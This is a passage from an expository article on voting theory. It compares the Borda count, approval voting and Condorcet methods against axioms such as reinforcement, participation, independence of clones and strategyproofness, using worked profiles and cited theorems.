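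Brandt and colleagues also used a computer search to find the smallest electorates with this conflict. With three candidates, eight voters are enough, or five if the rule must be anonymous and neutral. For up to seven voters, they constructed a version of minimax that satisfies reinforcement, but its elaborate tie-breaking scores treat the candidates unequally.

These results sharpen Young and Levenglick's theorem, in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle* (1977), that the conflict is unavoidable with three or more candidates. H. Peyton Young had already proved in 1975 that the scoring rules are the only anonymous and neutral rules that satisfy reinforcement and continuity. Continuity means that a large enough group always prevails over a small one, except that the small group may break the large group's ties.

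If two electorates have the same Condorcet winner, that candidate also wins when the electorates merge, because pairwise margins add up just as Borda scores do. So a Condorcet method can violate reinforcement only if at least one of the electorates has no Condorcet winner.

The practical damage is also smaller than it may seem. In *Instant Runoff Voting and the Reinforcement Paradox*, McCune and Wilson (2025) study the problem in instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places. They divide the ballots from a 2022 Alaska state senate election into two groups that would each have elected Roger Holland, although Cathy Giessel won overall. They note that election officials must collect the full rankings in one place to find an instant-runoff winner, while under a scoring rule each precinct can report totals. Condorcet methods also violate reinforcement,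 but they don't have this problem, because precincts can report their tables of two-way vote counts and officials can add them up.

### Should balanced ballots cancel out?

Saari takes examples like the 11-voter profile as evidence against majority comparisons. The six added ballots rank each candidate first twice, second twice and last twice, so in his view they should cancel out and leave the winner unchanged. The Borda count elects B with or without them, but the Condorcet winner changes from A to B when they are added.

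Saari's explanation is that two-way votes discard the information that each voter has a consistent ranking. The six ballots produce votes of 4 to 2 for B over A, A over C and C over B. The totals would be the same if four voters each preferred B to A, A to C and C to B, and the other two had the opposite preferences. A Condorcet method therefore can't distinguish six voters with consistent rankings from six voters with cyclic preferences.

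A defender of Condorcet methods can reply that the six ballots are balanced only across all three candidates, since four of the six voters prefer B to A. If C withdrew, the votes would not cancel out, and the Borda count itself would elect B by 4 to 2 on these ballots. A led B by only one vote among the first five voters, so it is not surprising that six more voters could reverse that lead.

Both sides agree that opposite ballots, such as ABC and CBA, cancel. Cycles such as ABC, BCA and CAB cancel under every scoring rule, including plurality. The Borda count cancels both. Whether this is an advantage depends again on whether C's position should matter when society chooses between A and B.

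### The axioms behind the Borda count and approval voting

Young turned the idea of cancellation into a theorem in 1974. The Borda count is the only rule on complete rankings that satisfies four axioms:

- Neutrality: the rule treats all candidates alike. Without this axiom, a rule for three candidates could double A's sum of margins before comparing it with the others.
- Reinforcement: without it, minimax would qualify.
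- Faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's favourite wins. Without it, a rule could declare a tie in every election.
- Cancellation: if every one-to-one contest is tied, all candidates tie. Without it, plurality would qualify.

Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *The Borda Class*, call cancellation the most critical of the four axioms for identifying the Borda count. A short proof for three candidates shows what cancellation does.

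1. Only margins matter. Let P and Q be two electorates with the same margins, and let R contain the reverse of every ballot in P. Merging R with either P or Q ties every contest, so cancellation makes all candidates tie. Now merge all three. If we add P to the tied group Q and R, reinforcement says that P's winners win. If we add Q to the tied group P and R, Q's winners win. P and Q must therefore elect the same candidates.
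2. Cycles don't matter. By neutrality, the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB tie all three candidates, so adding them never changes the winners. With three candidates, two electorates that give everyone the same sum of margins can differ only by such cycles. The result therefore depends only on these sums, which order the candidates exactly as their Borda scores do.
3. Higher scores win. By faithfulness and reinforcement, ABC and ACB together elect A. ABC and BAC together elect A and B. If C were among their winners, adding a CAB ballot would have to make C win alone, but those three ballots have the same margins as a single ABC ballot, which elects A. Copies of these two pairs, with the names exchanged where necessary, can reproduce the sums of margins of any electorate that has been copied often enough. Reinforcement then gives victory to the candidates with the highest Borda scores.

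Other sets of axioms also lead to the Borda count. In *A further characterization of Borda ranking method*, Nitzan and Rubinstein replace faithfulness with monotonicity and don't require individual voters to have consistent rankings. In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin starts from a weakened form of IIA.

The axioms that single out approval voting are similar to those for the Borda count. Carlos Alós-Ferrer showed in 2006 that reinforcement, faithfulness and cancellation are enough, without assuming neutrality. Because voters submit approvals rather than rankings, faithfulness here means that a lone voter's approved candidates all win, and cancellation means that all candidates tie if they have the same number of approvals.

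The first step of the proof above then shows that only approval totals matter. In the five-voter profile, if all voters approve their top two candidates, A has 3 approvals, B has 5 and C has 2. We get the same totals if two voters approve all three candidates, one approves A and B, and two approve only B. B is the only candidate all five of these voters approve, so faithfulness and reinforcement imply that B alone wins. Any other set of totals can also be produced by nested ballots like these.

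Reinforcement therefore can't settle the choice between the Borda count and approval voting, because both satisfy it by adding up points. They differ in whether candidates tie when they have equal support in one-to-one contests or when they have equal numbers of approvals, which depends on whether the ballot asks voters to rank candidates or approve them.

### Two ways around the conflict

A Condorcet method can satisfy a form of reinforcement if elections produce a ranking instead of a winner, and reinforcement applies only when two electorates choose the same complete ranking. Kemeny's rule satisfies this version because disagreements with the ballots add up, so a ranking with the fewest disagreements in each electorate also has the fewest in the merged one. Young and Levenglick proved that Kemeny's rule is the only neutral ranking rule that satisfies both this version and a Condorcet condition.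 Under their condition, y may not be ranked directly above x if a majority prefers x to y, and tied neighbours may be ranked in either order.

The 11-voter profile shows how the conflict disappears. The first five voters produce the Kemeny ranking ABC. The six added voters produce a tie between ACB, CBA and BAC, with eight disagreements each. Both groups have a Kemeny ranking with A on top, but they have no full ranking in common, so the axiom doesn't restrict the merged result. That result is BAC, with 13 disagreements against 14 for ABC. Applying the axiom to rankings is a good answer if the group needs a full ranking. It helps less if the group only wants to fill one office, because A still wins or ties in each group and loses to B when they merge.

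Another solution is to let the rule return a lottery over candidates. Two lotteries can be compared by the average margin between a candidate drawn from one and a candidate drawn from the other. A maximal lottery does at least as well as every other lottery in this comparison. A Condorcet winner gets probability 1, and if there is none, several candidates share the probability. In the first section's cycle of five ABC, four BCA and two CAB ballots, A beats B by 3, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. The maximal lottery gives A a chance of 7/11, C 3/11 and B, the Borda winner, only 1/11, because each candidate's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two.

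*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) shows that maximal lotteries are Condorcet-consistent and also satisfy a version of reinforcement, in which any lottery chosen by both of two electorates is also chosen when they merge. This again follows from addition, because a lottery with a nonnegative average margin against every other lottery in both electorates also has one in the merged electorate. In the 11-voter profile, the first group's lottery selects A for certain, and the second group's gives each candidate one chance in three. Since the two groups choose different lotteries, B can win the merged election without violating the axiom.

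This version is slightly weaker than full reinforcement, because merging the electorates can make other lotteries acceptable alongside the common one. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB give A, B and C equal chances, as do their three reversals, but merging the two groups ties every contest and makes all lotteries acceptable. Brandl and colleagues note that the two versions coincide whenever the maximal lottery is unique, as it always is with an odd number of voters. The larger drawback is the use of chance, which they concede would be highly controversial in a presidential election. They suggest using lotteries for decisions such as where coworkers have lunch each day.

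### When a candidate gains support

A candidate can gain support when existing voters move the candidate up their ballots or when new supporters vote. Monotonicity concerns the first case. It requires that a winner still win if some voters move that candidate up and change nothing else. The Borda count satisfies it because each step up gives the winner one point and takes one from the candidate who drops below. Approval voting satisfies it because an extra approval only adds to the winner's total.

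Most of the usual Condorcet methods are monotonic too. Under minimax, moving the winner up on a ballot can't worsen that candidate's margins or improve anyone else's. Schulze (2019) presents another monotonic method in *A new monotonic, clone-independent, reversal symmetric, and Condorcet-consistent single-winner election method*. Baldwin's and Nanson's rules, which eliminate candidates by their Borda scores, are not monotonic. There are also stronger requirements with a similar purpose. Woodall (1997), in *Monotonicity of single-seat preferential election rules*, distinguishes nine forms of monotonicity and shows that Condorcet's principle conflicts with many of them.

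The Borda count has a clear advantage over Condorcet methods in satisfying participation, the requirement that no voter get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. If adding a ballot changes the winner from x to y, that ballot must have given y more points than x, so the voter prefers y. The same argument works for approval voting. A new ballot can change the winner from x to y only if it approves y and not x, and a sincere voter who casts it prefers y.

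Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise the Borda winner. Under this rule, a voter can make their first choice lose by voting for it sincerely. In the cycle of five ABC, four BCA and two CAB ballots, B is the Borda winner and is elected. If one BAC ballot is added, B still wins. If a second BAC ballot is added, A beats both B and C by 7 votes to 6, so A becomes the Condorcet winner and is elected instead of B.

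Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that with at least four candidates and 25 voters, every Condorcet-consistent rule that always elects a single winner violates participation. Kardel later reduced the number of voters to 21, and Brandt, Geist and Peters reduced it to 12 in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016). Their proof assumes, for contradiction, that participation holds. It also starts from a set of ballots without a Condorcet winner: two ABDC, two DCAB, three BDCA and three CABD. Exchanging A with D and B with C leaves this set of ten ballots unchanged, so it is enough to consider the case where A or B wins.

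1. Two ABCD voters join. The winner must still be A or B, or they would have done better to stay away.
2. Suppose A wins among these twelve. Two BDCA voters leave. They rank A last, so A must keep winning, because otherwise they would gain by leaving. Then an ACDB voter joins, and A must still win. But C now beats every rival by 6 votes to 5.
3. So B must win among the twelve. A DCAB voter, who ranks B last, leaves, and B must keep winning. When two CABD voters also leave, the winner must be B or D, because they can't gain by leaving.
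4. If B wins, two BADC voters join and B must keep winning. But A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
5. If D wins, an ABCD voter leaves and three DCBA voters join, and D must keep winning. But B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

Every case leads to a contradiction. Any additional candidates can go at the bottom of every ballot, where participation and Condorcet-consistency prevent them from winning.

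The number 12 can't be reduced further. For four candidates and up to 11 voters, the computer found a rule that meets both requirements. It is a table that assigns a winner to each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. In 99.8 percent of them, it picks a minimax winner. In principle, a small committee could use this table, but familiar rules fail much earlier. The limits also depend on whether a rule may return ties or lotteries:

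| Condorcet-consistent rule, four candidates | Participation possible up to | Impossible from |
|---|---|---|
| Single winner | 11 voters | 12 voters |
| Single winner, always one of the minimax winners | 6 | 7 |
| Single winner, always one of the Kemeny winners | 3 | 4 |
| Ties allowed, voters judge a tie by its best candidate | 16 | 17 |
| Ties allowed, voters judge a tie by its worst candidate | 13 | 14 |
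| Lottery | 11 | 12 |

For lotteries, participation requires that voting never lower a voter's chance of getting one of their top k candidates, for any k. Maximal lotteries therefore avoid the conflict with reinforcement but not the conflict with participation. Brandt and colleagues point out that some Condorcet methods satisfy weaker forms of participation, which leave certain sets or lotteries unranked.

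With three candidates, a Condorcet method can satisfy participation. Moulin proved that minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties never makes a voter regret voting. Ranked pairs, Schulze's rule and Kemeny's rule coincide with minimax when there are only three candidates, so they also satisfy participation. According to *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, so do Stable Voting and Nanson's rule, which always choose from among the minimax winners. Copeland's rule, the top cycle, Black's rule and Baldwin's rule violate participation. The paper proves that every Condorcet-consistent rule that satisfies participation with three candidates must choose from among the minimax winners, provided that duplicating every ballot doesn't change the result. The proof assumes that voters judge a tied result by its best candidate.

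In the cycle used against Black's rule, minimax elects A, the only candidate a Condorcet method can elect if adding voters who rank the winner first must never make that winner lose. If B won, adding two BAC voters would make A win instead. If C won, adding six CBA voters would make B the Condorcet winner.

Minimax keeps part of this advantage with more candidates: a new voter who ranks a current winner first cannot make that candidate lose. The ballot improves the winner's margin against every rival by one, while any other candidate's worst margin improves by at most one. Joaquín Pérez found in 2001 that most common Condorcet methods lack even this weaker property.

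## Can a losing candidate change who wins?

Under the Borda count, a candidate with no chance of winning can decide who does. In the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA), C finishes last, yet C's withdrawal would change the winner from B to A. Three axioms forbid different versions of this, and they are easy to confuse:

- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) keeps the candidates and changes the ballots. Moving other candidates up or down must not affect the social choice between x and y.
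- Independence of losers keeps the voters' opinions and changes the list of candidates. If a candidate who didn't win withdraws, the result must stay the same.
- Independence of clones also changes the list, but covers only candidates whom every voter ranks next to each other. Adding or removing one of them must not change whether the group wins or whether anyone outside it wins.

The Borda count violates all three. The five-voter profile shows the last two violations, because B and C are next to each other on every ballot.

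### What Arrow's theorem rules out

The economist Kenneth Arrow published his impossibility theorem in 1950 and 1951. It concerns rules that turn a profile into a social ranking of all the candidates, with ties allowed. As Maskin states it, no such rule can meet these four conditions if there are three or more candidates:

- It produces a ranking for every possible profile.
- If every voter prefers x to y, it ranks x above y.
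- No single voter's preferences always determine the social ranking.
- It satisfies IIA.

Nearly every rule that people use or study meets the theorem's first three conditions and therefore violates IIA.

A cycle shows why this holds for the rules compared here. If the ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB, moving C to the bottom of each gives ABC, BAC and ABC without changing any voter's preference between A and B. The Borda count, plurality and every Condorcet method rank A above B on the new ballots, so IIA requires A above B on the original ballots too. Moving A to the bottom instead shows that B must be above C, and moving B to the bottom shows that C must be above A. No ranking can satisfy all three requirements. Arrow's theorem is stronger than this argument because it doesn't assume that the majority prevails between two candidates.

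The Borda count and Condorcet methods therefore both violate IIA, but a Condorcet method can reverse its choice between x and y only if at least one of the two profiles has no Condorcet winner. If x is the Condorcet winner in one profile, y can't be the Condorcet winner in the other, because x still beats y. The Borda count can reverse its choice even when both profiles have a Condorcet winner. When the two BCA voters switch to BAC, the Borda winner changes from B to A, although A is the Condorcet winner both times.

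### When a loser withdraws

Under a Condorcet method, a Condorcet winner still wins if any loser withdraws, because they beat every remaining candidate head to head. In a three-candidate cycle, however, the winner loses head to head to one rival, who wins if the third candidate withdraws. Any rule that picks a single winner from such a cycle and follows the majority between two candidates therefore violates independence of losers. The top cycle rule avoids this only by declaring a three-way tie.

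Holliday and Pacuit (2021), in *Split Cycle*, argue that independence of losers is too strong a requirement. They think that in a cycle the candidate with the narrowest defeat should win, even though that candidate would lose a two-way race against one of the others. They define a spoiler more narrowly: b is a spoiler for a if a would win without b, a majority prefers a to b, and neither wins when both run.

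C is a spoiler for A in the five-voter profile even by this narrower definition, since a majority prefers A to C.

The Borda count does better in another of their examples, a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Of 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive third. Another 29 rank the Democrat first, the Progressive second and the Republican third, and the remaining 34 rank the Progressive first, the Democrat second and the Republican third. Instant runoff eliminates the Democrat and elects the Progressive, but without the Republican, the Democrat would have beaten the Progressive 66 to 34. Under the Borda count the Democrat wins with 129 points, against 97 for the Progressive and 74 for the Republican. Since instant runoff is independent of clones, the example shows that this axiom alone doesn't prevent spoilers.

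Holliday and Pacuit's method, Split Cycle, never allows a spoiler in their sense. It discards the weakest victory in every cycle and elects everyone who is then undefeated, which is also the first step of Stable Voting. Schulze's rule and ranked pairs both allow such spoilers, but Split Cycle produces more ties. In random elections with very many voters, it elects an average of 1.03 candidates when five are running, 1.16 with ten and 1.62 with thirty.

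### Why clones help under the Borda count

Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones in 1987 with a story from his childhood. At 12, he was running for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to 12 for Michelle and 11 for Charlotte. If all 23 of the girls' voters ranked him last, the plan would have failed under the Borda count, which would have given him 26 points and each girl at least 34.

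Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2022), in *Obvious Independence of Clones*, call plurality "clone-negative" and the Borda count "clone-positive", because extra clones hurt a candidate under plurality and help under the Borda count. It is easy to work out how many clones a candidate needs. Suppose N(a, b) voters prefer a to b and a smaller number N(b, a) prefer b to a. Now put q clones of b directly below b on every ballot:

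| Ballot | Voters | Points for a | Points for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, clones | N(a, b) | q + 1 | q |
| b, clones, a | N(b, a) | 0 | q + 1 |

On each ballot of the first kind a leads by one point, and on each ballot of the second kind b leads by q + 1. So b wins when (q + 1) × N(b, a) is greater than N(a, b), which is the same as

q > (N(a, b) − N(b, a)) / N(b, a).

If a leads by 62 voters to 38, b needs more than 24/38, or about 0.63, clones to win, so one is enough. With one clone, b beats a by 138 points to 124. If a leads by 90 to 10, b needs more than 8 clones. Eight produce a tie at 810 points, and a ninth lets b win by 910 to 900. If nobody prefers b to a, no number of clones can make b win.

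With more candidates, each clone of b placed this way still gains b one point on a rival from each voter who prefers b to that rival. Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko (2011) conclude in *Cloning in Elections* that enough clones can give any candidate at least a tie for first place, unless every voter prefers the same rival to that candidate.

This calculation assumes that everyone, including a's supporters, ranks b above the clones, which a campaign manager can't dictate. If voters put b and each clone first equally often, cloning doesn't help the minority side in a two-way race. For example, if 62 voters prefer a, 38 prefer b, and b has one clone, then a gets 124 points while b and the clone get 88 each. Further clones would increase a's lead.

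But the manager can clone a weaker ally instead. In an example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank the candidates ACBD and one ranks them DCBA, which gives A 9 points and C 8. If three copies of B run instead of one, C beats A by 16 to 15 no matter how voters order the copies, even though three of the four voters still rank A first.

Clones that voters rank in no consistent order can help a candidate only against rivals whom that candidate beats head to head. They can therefore help a Condorcet winner who would otherwise lose. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 but loses the Borda count by 101 points to 109. If 17 copies of A join the race, B's score rises to 789, while A and the copies average 789.5, so at least one of them must outscore B, however voters order them.

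Plurality has the opposite weakness, because clones can split first places, but only if voters disagree about which clone is best. If everybody ranks a new clone directly below the original, the first-place counts of the existing candidates don't change. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, proves that plurality is the only anonymous and neutral rule that satisfies reinforcement and always ignores such a clone. Clones ranked this way make the Borda count fail in the formula above.

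No other choice of points solves the problem. Suppose that within every group of voters who rank the original candidates the same way, the same fraction, strictly between 0 and 1, ranks the cloned candidate above the clone. Goto shows that if there can be four or more candidates, the only scoring rule whose choice among the original candidates never changes when the clone is added is the one that always declares everyone tied.

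### Which Condorcet methods resist clones?

All clones have the same margin against any given outsider. A Condorcet method can still fail clone independence if it counts the clones or considers their victories over each other.

Copeland's rule and Kemeny's rule fail because their results can depend on the number of clones. In the first section's cycle of five ABC, four BCA and two CAB ballots, A beats B by 3, B beats C by 7 and C beats A by 1. If a clone of C is added directly below C on every ballot, A has two defeats instead of one and drops out of Copeland's three-way tie. Kemeny's rule elects A in the original cycle because the ranking ABC overrides only C's victory over A, which has a margin of 1. With three clones of C, ranking A first, B second and C and its clones last overrides four victories over A, for a total margin of 4. Ranking B first, C and its clones next and A last overrides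 only A's victory over B, which has a margin of 3, so B wins.

Minimax violates independence of clones because it counts the clones' defeats by one another. Suppose nine voters cast two ABCD ballots, two BCAD, one CABD, one DABC, one DBCA and two DCAB. A, B and C are clones, and each of them beats D by 5 votes to 4. But A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 6 to 3. Minimax elects D, whose worst defeat is by one vote. If any two of the clones had stayed out, the remaining one would have beaten D.

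Schulze's rule avoids both problems, because passing through several clones never makes a chain of victories stronger. If a chain enters the group at one clone and leaves from another, it could leave from the first instead, which has the same margin against the next outsider. The shorter chain omits the victories inside the group, so it is at least as strong. Extra clones therefore never increase the strength of the strongest chain from one outsider to another, and the same argument works for chains between an outsider and the group. Split Cycle is also independent of clones.

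Whether ranked pairs is independent of clones depends on how it handles ties. If two victories have the same margin, the winner can depend on which one the rule considers first. Tideman's original version elects every candidate who wins under at least one order. It resists clones if there are no tied contests or equal margins apart from those that clones inevitably produce, but Thomas Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that it can fail otherwise. They proposed breaking ties by one designated voter's ballot, which restores clone independence but gives that voter a special role. Another version elects every candidate who would win if some voter's ballot were used to break ties, which treats voters equally and still resists clones. These details matter little in an election with thousands of voters, but equal margins often occur in a committee of nine.

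Independence of clones ensures that a party isn't hurt by running several clones, but not that its best candidate wins. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, study a stronger axiom, composition consistency, that also covers the choice within a group. It requires a rule to give the same result if it first treats each group of clones as a single candidate and then chooses among the members of the winning group.

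Schulze's rule and Split Cycle violate composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose among the clones in a winning group as if only they were running. Suppose 15 voters cast six BCAD ballots, five DCBA, two ADBC and two ADCB. B and C are clones because every voter ranks them next to each other, and their group wins. B beats C by 8 to 7, so B should win alone, but both rules declare a tie between B and C because the cycle that includes A and D cancels B's narrow victory over C.

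| Rule | Independent of clones? | Composition-consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland, minimax, Kemeny | No | No |
| Ranked pairs, every tie-breaking order allowed | Only under the conditions on ties | No |
| Ranked pairs, any voter's ballot may break ties | Yes | No |
| Top cycle, Schulze, Split Cycle | Yes | No |
| Ranked pairs, one designated voter breaks ties | Yes | Yes |

*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* also describes a procedure that makes any neutral rule composition-consistent by choosing first among groups of clones and then within them. The procedure preserves anonymity and Condorcet-consistency, but it can make a rule lose monotonicity and participation, because changing or adding a single ballot can stop two candidates from being clones.

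### Candidates who are almost clones

Perfect clones are rare in large elections. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, examined 1,070 local elections in Scotland and found none, although parties often ran several candidates. Independence of clones does not guarantee that a rule will also cope with two candidates whom nearly every voter ranks next to each other.

A short proof shows that it can't always do so. Take k ballots ABC, k ballots CBA and one ballot ACB. B and C are perfect clones because every voter ranks them next to each other, and only the last voter separates A and B. Suppose that when one member of either pair wins and then withdraws, the other must win.

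- If A wins and withdraws, B should win, but C beats B by one vote.
- If B wins and withdraws, C should win, but A beats C by one vote.
- If C wins and withdraws, B should win, but A beats B by one vote.

Since k can be as large as we like, the exception can be one voter in a million. No rule that elects the majority's choice between two candidates can meet this requirement.

The requirement is perhaps too strict, since the last voter ranks A first and B last. Delemazure also considers a weaker requirement, under which at least one of the two near-clones must be able to withdraw without changing whether the pair or any outsider wins. Every Condorcet method satisfies this when there is a Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs and Schulze's rule also satisfy it when there are three candidates and a single winner, but they can violate it with four or more candidates, however close the pair is to being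 perfect clones. On real ballots, independence of clones still seems to help. When at least 80 percent of voters in a Scottish election ranked two candidates next to each other, ranked pairs met the strict requirement in 94 percent of cases and the Borda count in 84 percent.

### Does approval voting avoid the problem?

Approval voting satisfies IIA if every voter's approvals stay fixed. The order of any two candidates then depends only on their own approval totals, which no other candidate's entry or withdrawal can change. A clone whom the same voters approve ties with the original. Satisfying IIA in this way doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because approvals are not rankings. Maskin places approval voting outside Arrow's framework for this reason.

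Under approval voting, voters must be free to approve as many candidates as they like, because requiring a fixed number of votes can let an added candidate change the winner. Elkind and colleagues imagine a competition in which everyone votes for exactly two cameras. Sixty percent of voters rank Sony first, Nikon second and Kodak third, and the rest rank them in the opposite order, so everyone votes for Nikon and it wins. If a second Sony model is added, the Sony supporters vote for both Sonys, and one of them wins.

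A more serious objection is that voters may decide whom to approve based on who is running. Suppose the three ABC voters approve both A and B to keep C out, while the two BCA voters approve only B. B wins by 5 approvals to 3. If C withdraws, approving both remaining candidates has no effect on the result, so the ABC voters would do better to approve only A, who then wins by 3 to 2. C's withdrawal has changed the winner without changing anyone's ranking of A and B, just as it does under the Borda count.

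If the voters don't adjust their approvals when C's withdrawal leaves only A and B, B still wins by 5 to 3, although three of the five voters prefer A. Approval voting then satisfies the axiom but can violate majority rule between two candidates. If voters instead approve exactly one candidate in every two-way race, approval voting becomes majority rule in those races, and the argument about cycles applies to it as well, so it can violate the axiom.

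Defenders of approval voting can accept B's victory if approving a candidate means that the candidate meets a fixed standard, because B is then acceptable to every voter and A is acceptable to only three. This defence requires voters to judge each candidate without regard to the other candidates, which no one can verify from the ballots alone.

### A weaker condition that singles out the Borda count

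Maskin thinks Arrow's condition is too strict because it ignores the evidence that rankings give about strength of preference. His modified IIA requires the social ranking of x and y to stay the same between two profiles only if each voter keeps x and y in the same order, with the same number of candidates between them. The Borda count satisfies this condition because the difference between the Borda scores of x and y depends only on that order and that number for each voter.

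Condorcet methods violate even this weaker condition. On the ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, an anonymous and neutral rule must declare a three-way tie. If the third voter switches from CAB to ABC, A is still directly above B on that ballot, so modified IIA requires A and B to remain tied. The Borda count keeps them tied, with 4 points each. But A now beats both rivals by 2 votes to 1, so every Condorcet method elects A alone.

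Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only continuous ranking rule that satisfies modified IIA, works for every profile, treats voters alike and candidates alike, and meets two further conditions, positive responsiveness and ranking consistency. Positive responsiveness requires that a tie between x and y turn in x's favour if x rises relative to y on some ballots. Ranking consistency is a much weaker form of reinforcement. It requires only that if separate electorates produce the same complete ranking without ties, the top candidate stays on top when the electorates are merged. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules both satisfy ranking consistency, so it isn't what excludes them.

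The main idea of the proof is easiest to see if all ballots are ABC, BCA or CAB:

1. If each ballot has a third of the voters, all three candidates tie by symmetry.
2. A is directly above B on both ABC and CAB, so modified IIA treats the two ballots alike when comparing A with B. A and B therefore tie whenever these ballots together make up two thirds of the electorate.
3. By positive responsiveness, A ranks above B if the share is larger than two thirds, and below B if it is smaller.

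This is exactly the Borda threshold, since each BCA ballot puts B ahead by two points and every other ballot puts A ahead by one. Maskin shows that, with three candidates, any Borda tie between A and B is a mixture of four simple patterns. In two patterns, half the voters prefer A and half prefer B, with C between them on every ballot or on none. In the other two, a third of the voters rank C between A and B, and the remaining two thirds rank A and B next to each other in the opposite order. Each pattern must produce a tie, and ranking consistency and continuity extend this to the mixtures.

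Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of voters, but later work extends the result to finite electorates. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that with more than three candidates, modified IIA, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto principle imply the Borda count, without assuming ranking consistency. For three candidates, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructs rules that satisfy modified IIA and other sensible conditions but are far from the Borda count. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, replace continuity with the requirement that a small change in voters' preferences not affect the result too much.

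A different way of weakening IIA leads to a Condorcet method instead. *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) proposes Coherent IIA, which lets other candidates affect the choice between x and y through majority cycles. Together with five widely satisfied axioms, Coherent IIA singles out Split Cycle. Which of the two results one prefers depends on whether one thinks candidates ranked between x and y, or cycles involving x and y, are a legitimate reason to change the outcome.

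### Is C a spoiler?

The Borda count satisfies modified IIA but lets C decide the five-voter election. This is consistent with Maskin's claim, in a 2024 manuscript, that modified IIA is still strong enough to rule out spoilers, because he defines a spoiler narrowly, to capture vote-splitting.

Maskin's example uses three candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40 percent of voters rank them Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 25 percent rank them Rubio, Kasich, Trump; and 35 percent rank them Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality elects Trump, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25 percent who rank Rubio first moved him to last, Kasich would win. No voter ranks Rubio between the other two in either case, so modified IIA requires a voting method to put Kasich and Trump in the same order both times. The Borda count does this, with Kasich ahead of Trump by 20 points per 100 voters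 in both cases.

Arrow's framework has a fixed list of candidates, so Maskin treats a candidate who isn't running as one whom everybody ranks last. By his definition, a spoiler must change the result by moving from last place to first on some ballots. In the five-voter profile, C changes the result by moving from last place to second on the two ballots that rank B first. Because C takes no first places, C isn't a spoiler by Maskin's definition, but is one by Holliday and Pacuit's. The abstract of Maskin's published article (2025) no longer mentions spoilers and bases the argument only on strength of preference.

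The argument from strength of preference is weakest when two of the candidates are clones. Maskin assumes that an observer knows nothing that distinguishes the candidates, so each voter's three values are equally likely to be assigned to them in any order. On average, the gap between A and B is then larger when the voter ranks C between them. But if C closely resembles B, the observer knows something that distinguishes them from A, and the assumption fails. The ABC voters might value A at 100, B at 1 and C at 0, and the BCA voters might value B at 100, C at 99 and A at 0. The gap between A and B is 99 for the first group and 100 for the second, but the Borda count treats the second group's preference as twice as strong.

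Maskin answers doubts about this assumption by arguing that people often choose a voting rule before they know who the candidates will be, so all candidates are interchangeable to them. But parties nominate their candidates after they know the rule, and the Borda count rewards a party for adding a slightly weaker copy of its favourite. Anyone choosing the rule in advance can foresee this, so they have reason to expect that some candidates will be clones.

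## How easily can voters gain by misreporting their preferences?

A party can exploit the Borda count by nominating a clone of its candidate, and voters can exploit it by submitting a ranking that differs from their real one. A voting rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a better result by misreporting their preferences, whatever ballots the other voters cast.

Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved that almost no rule is strategyproof. Their theorem concerns rules that pick a single winner from the voters' rankings. Under any such rule, some voter in some profile can gain by misreporting, provided that three conditions hold:

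- Voters may submit any ranking.
- At least three candidates can win.
- No voter is a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the candidates who can win.

An example with three voters shows that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under any Condorcet method. Suppose the ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB, and the rule elects A, whom the BCA voter likes least. If this voter reports CBA instead, two of the three voters rank C first, so C is the Condorcet winner and is elected. If the rule elects B or C originally, the same argument works with the names exchanged. *Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) calls this strategy compromising, which means moving a candidate up to help that candidate win.

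Gibbard's version of the theorem also covers ballots that aren't rankings, so it applies to approval voting. There are exceptions when preferences are restricted. For example, if the candidates stand on a line from left to right, and each voter likes candidates less the farther they are to either side of that voter's favourite, electing the median voter's favourite is strategyproof. But Teplova and Ianovski object in *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda* that no real electorate fits this pattern. The useful question for the rules compared here is therefore how often and how easily voters can gain by misreporting.

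### Burying a rival under the Borda count

In the five-voter profile (three ballots ABC, two BCA), B wins the Borda count with 7 points to 6 for A and 2 for C. If two of the three ABC voters report ACB instead, A wins with 6 points to 5 for B and 4 for C. Ranking a strong rival lower than one's true preference is called burying. A's score doesn't change because A is still first on the same three ballots.

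Burying works well under the Borda count because a rival loses one point for each place it drops. A voter who honestly ranks A first and B second gives A a one-point lead over B. By moving B to the bottom, the voter raises that lead to m − 1 points, where m is the number of candidates. With ten candidates, one such ballot adds as much to A's lead over B as nine honest ones. Plurality is immune to burying because it counts only first choices.

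If too many voters bury, however, they can elect a candidate whom almost nobody wants. Suppose four voters rank the candidates ABC, five rank them BAC and two rank them CAB. A is both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, and nine of the eleven voters rank C last.

| Ballots changed | Borda scores of A, B, C | Borda winner | Winner under minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15, 14, 4 | A | A |
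| Two BAC voters report BCA | 13, 14, 6 | B | A |
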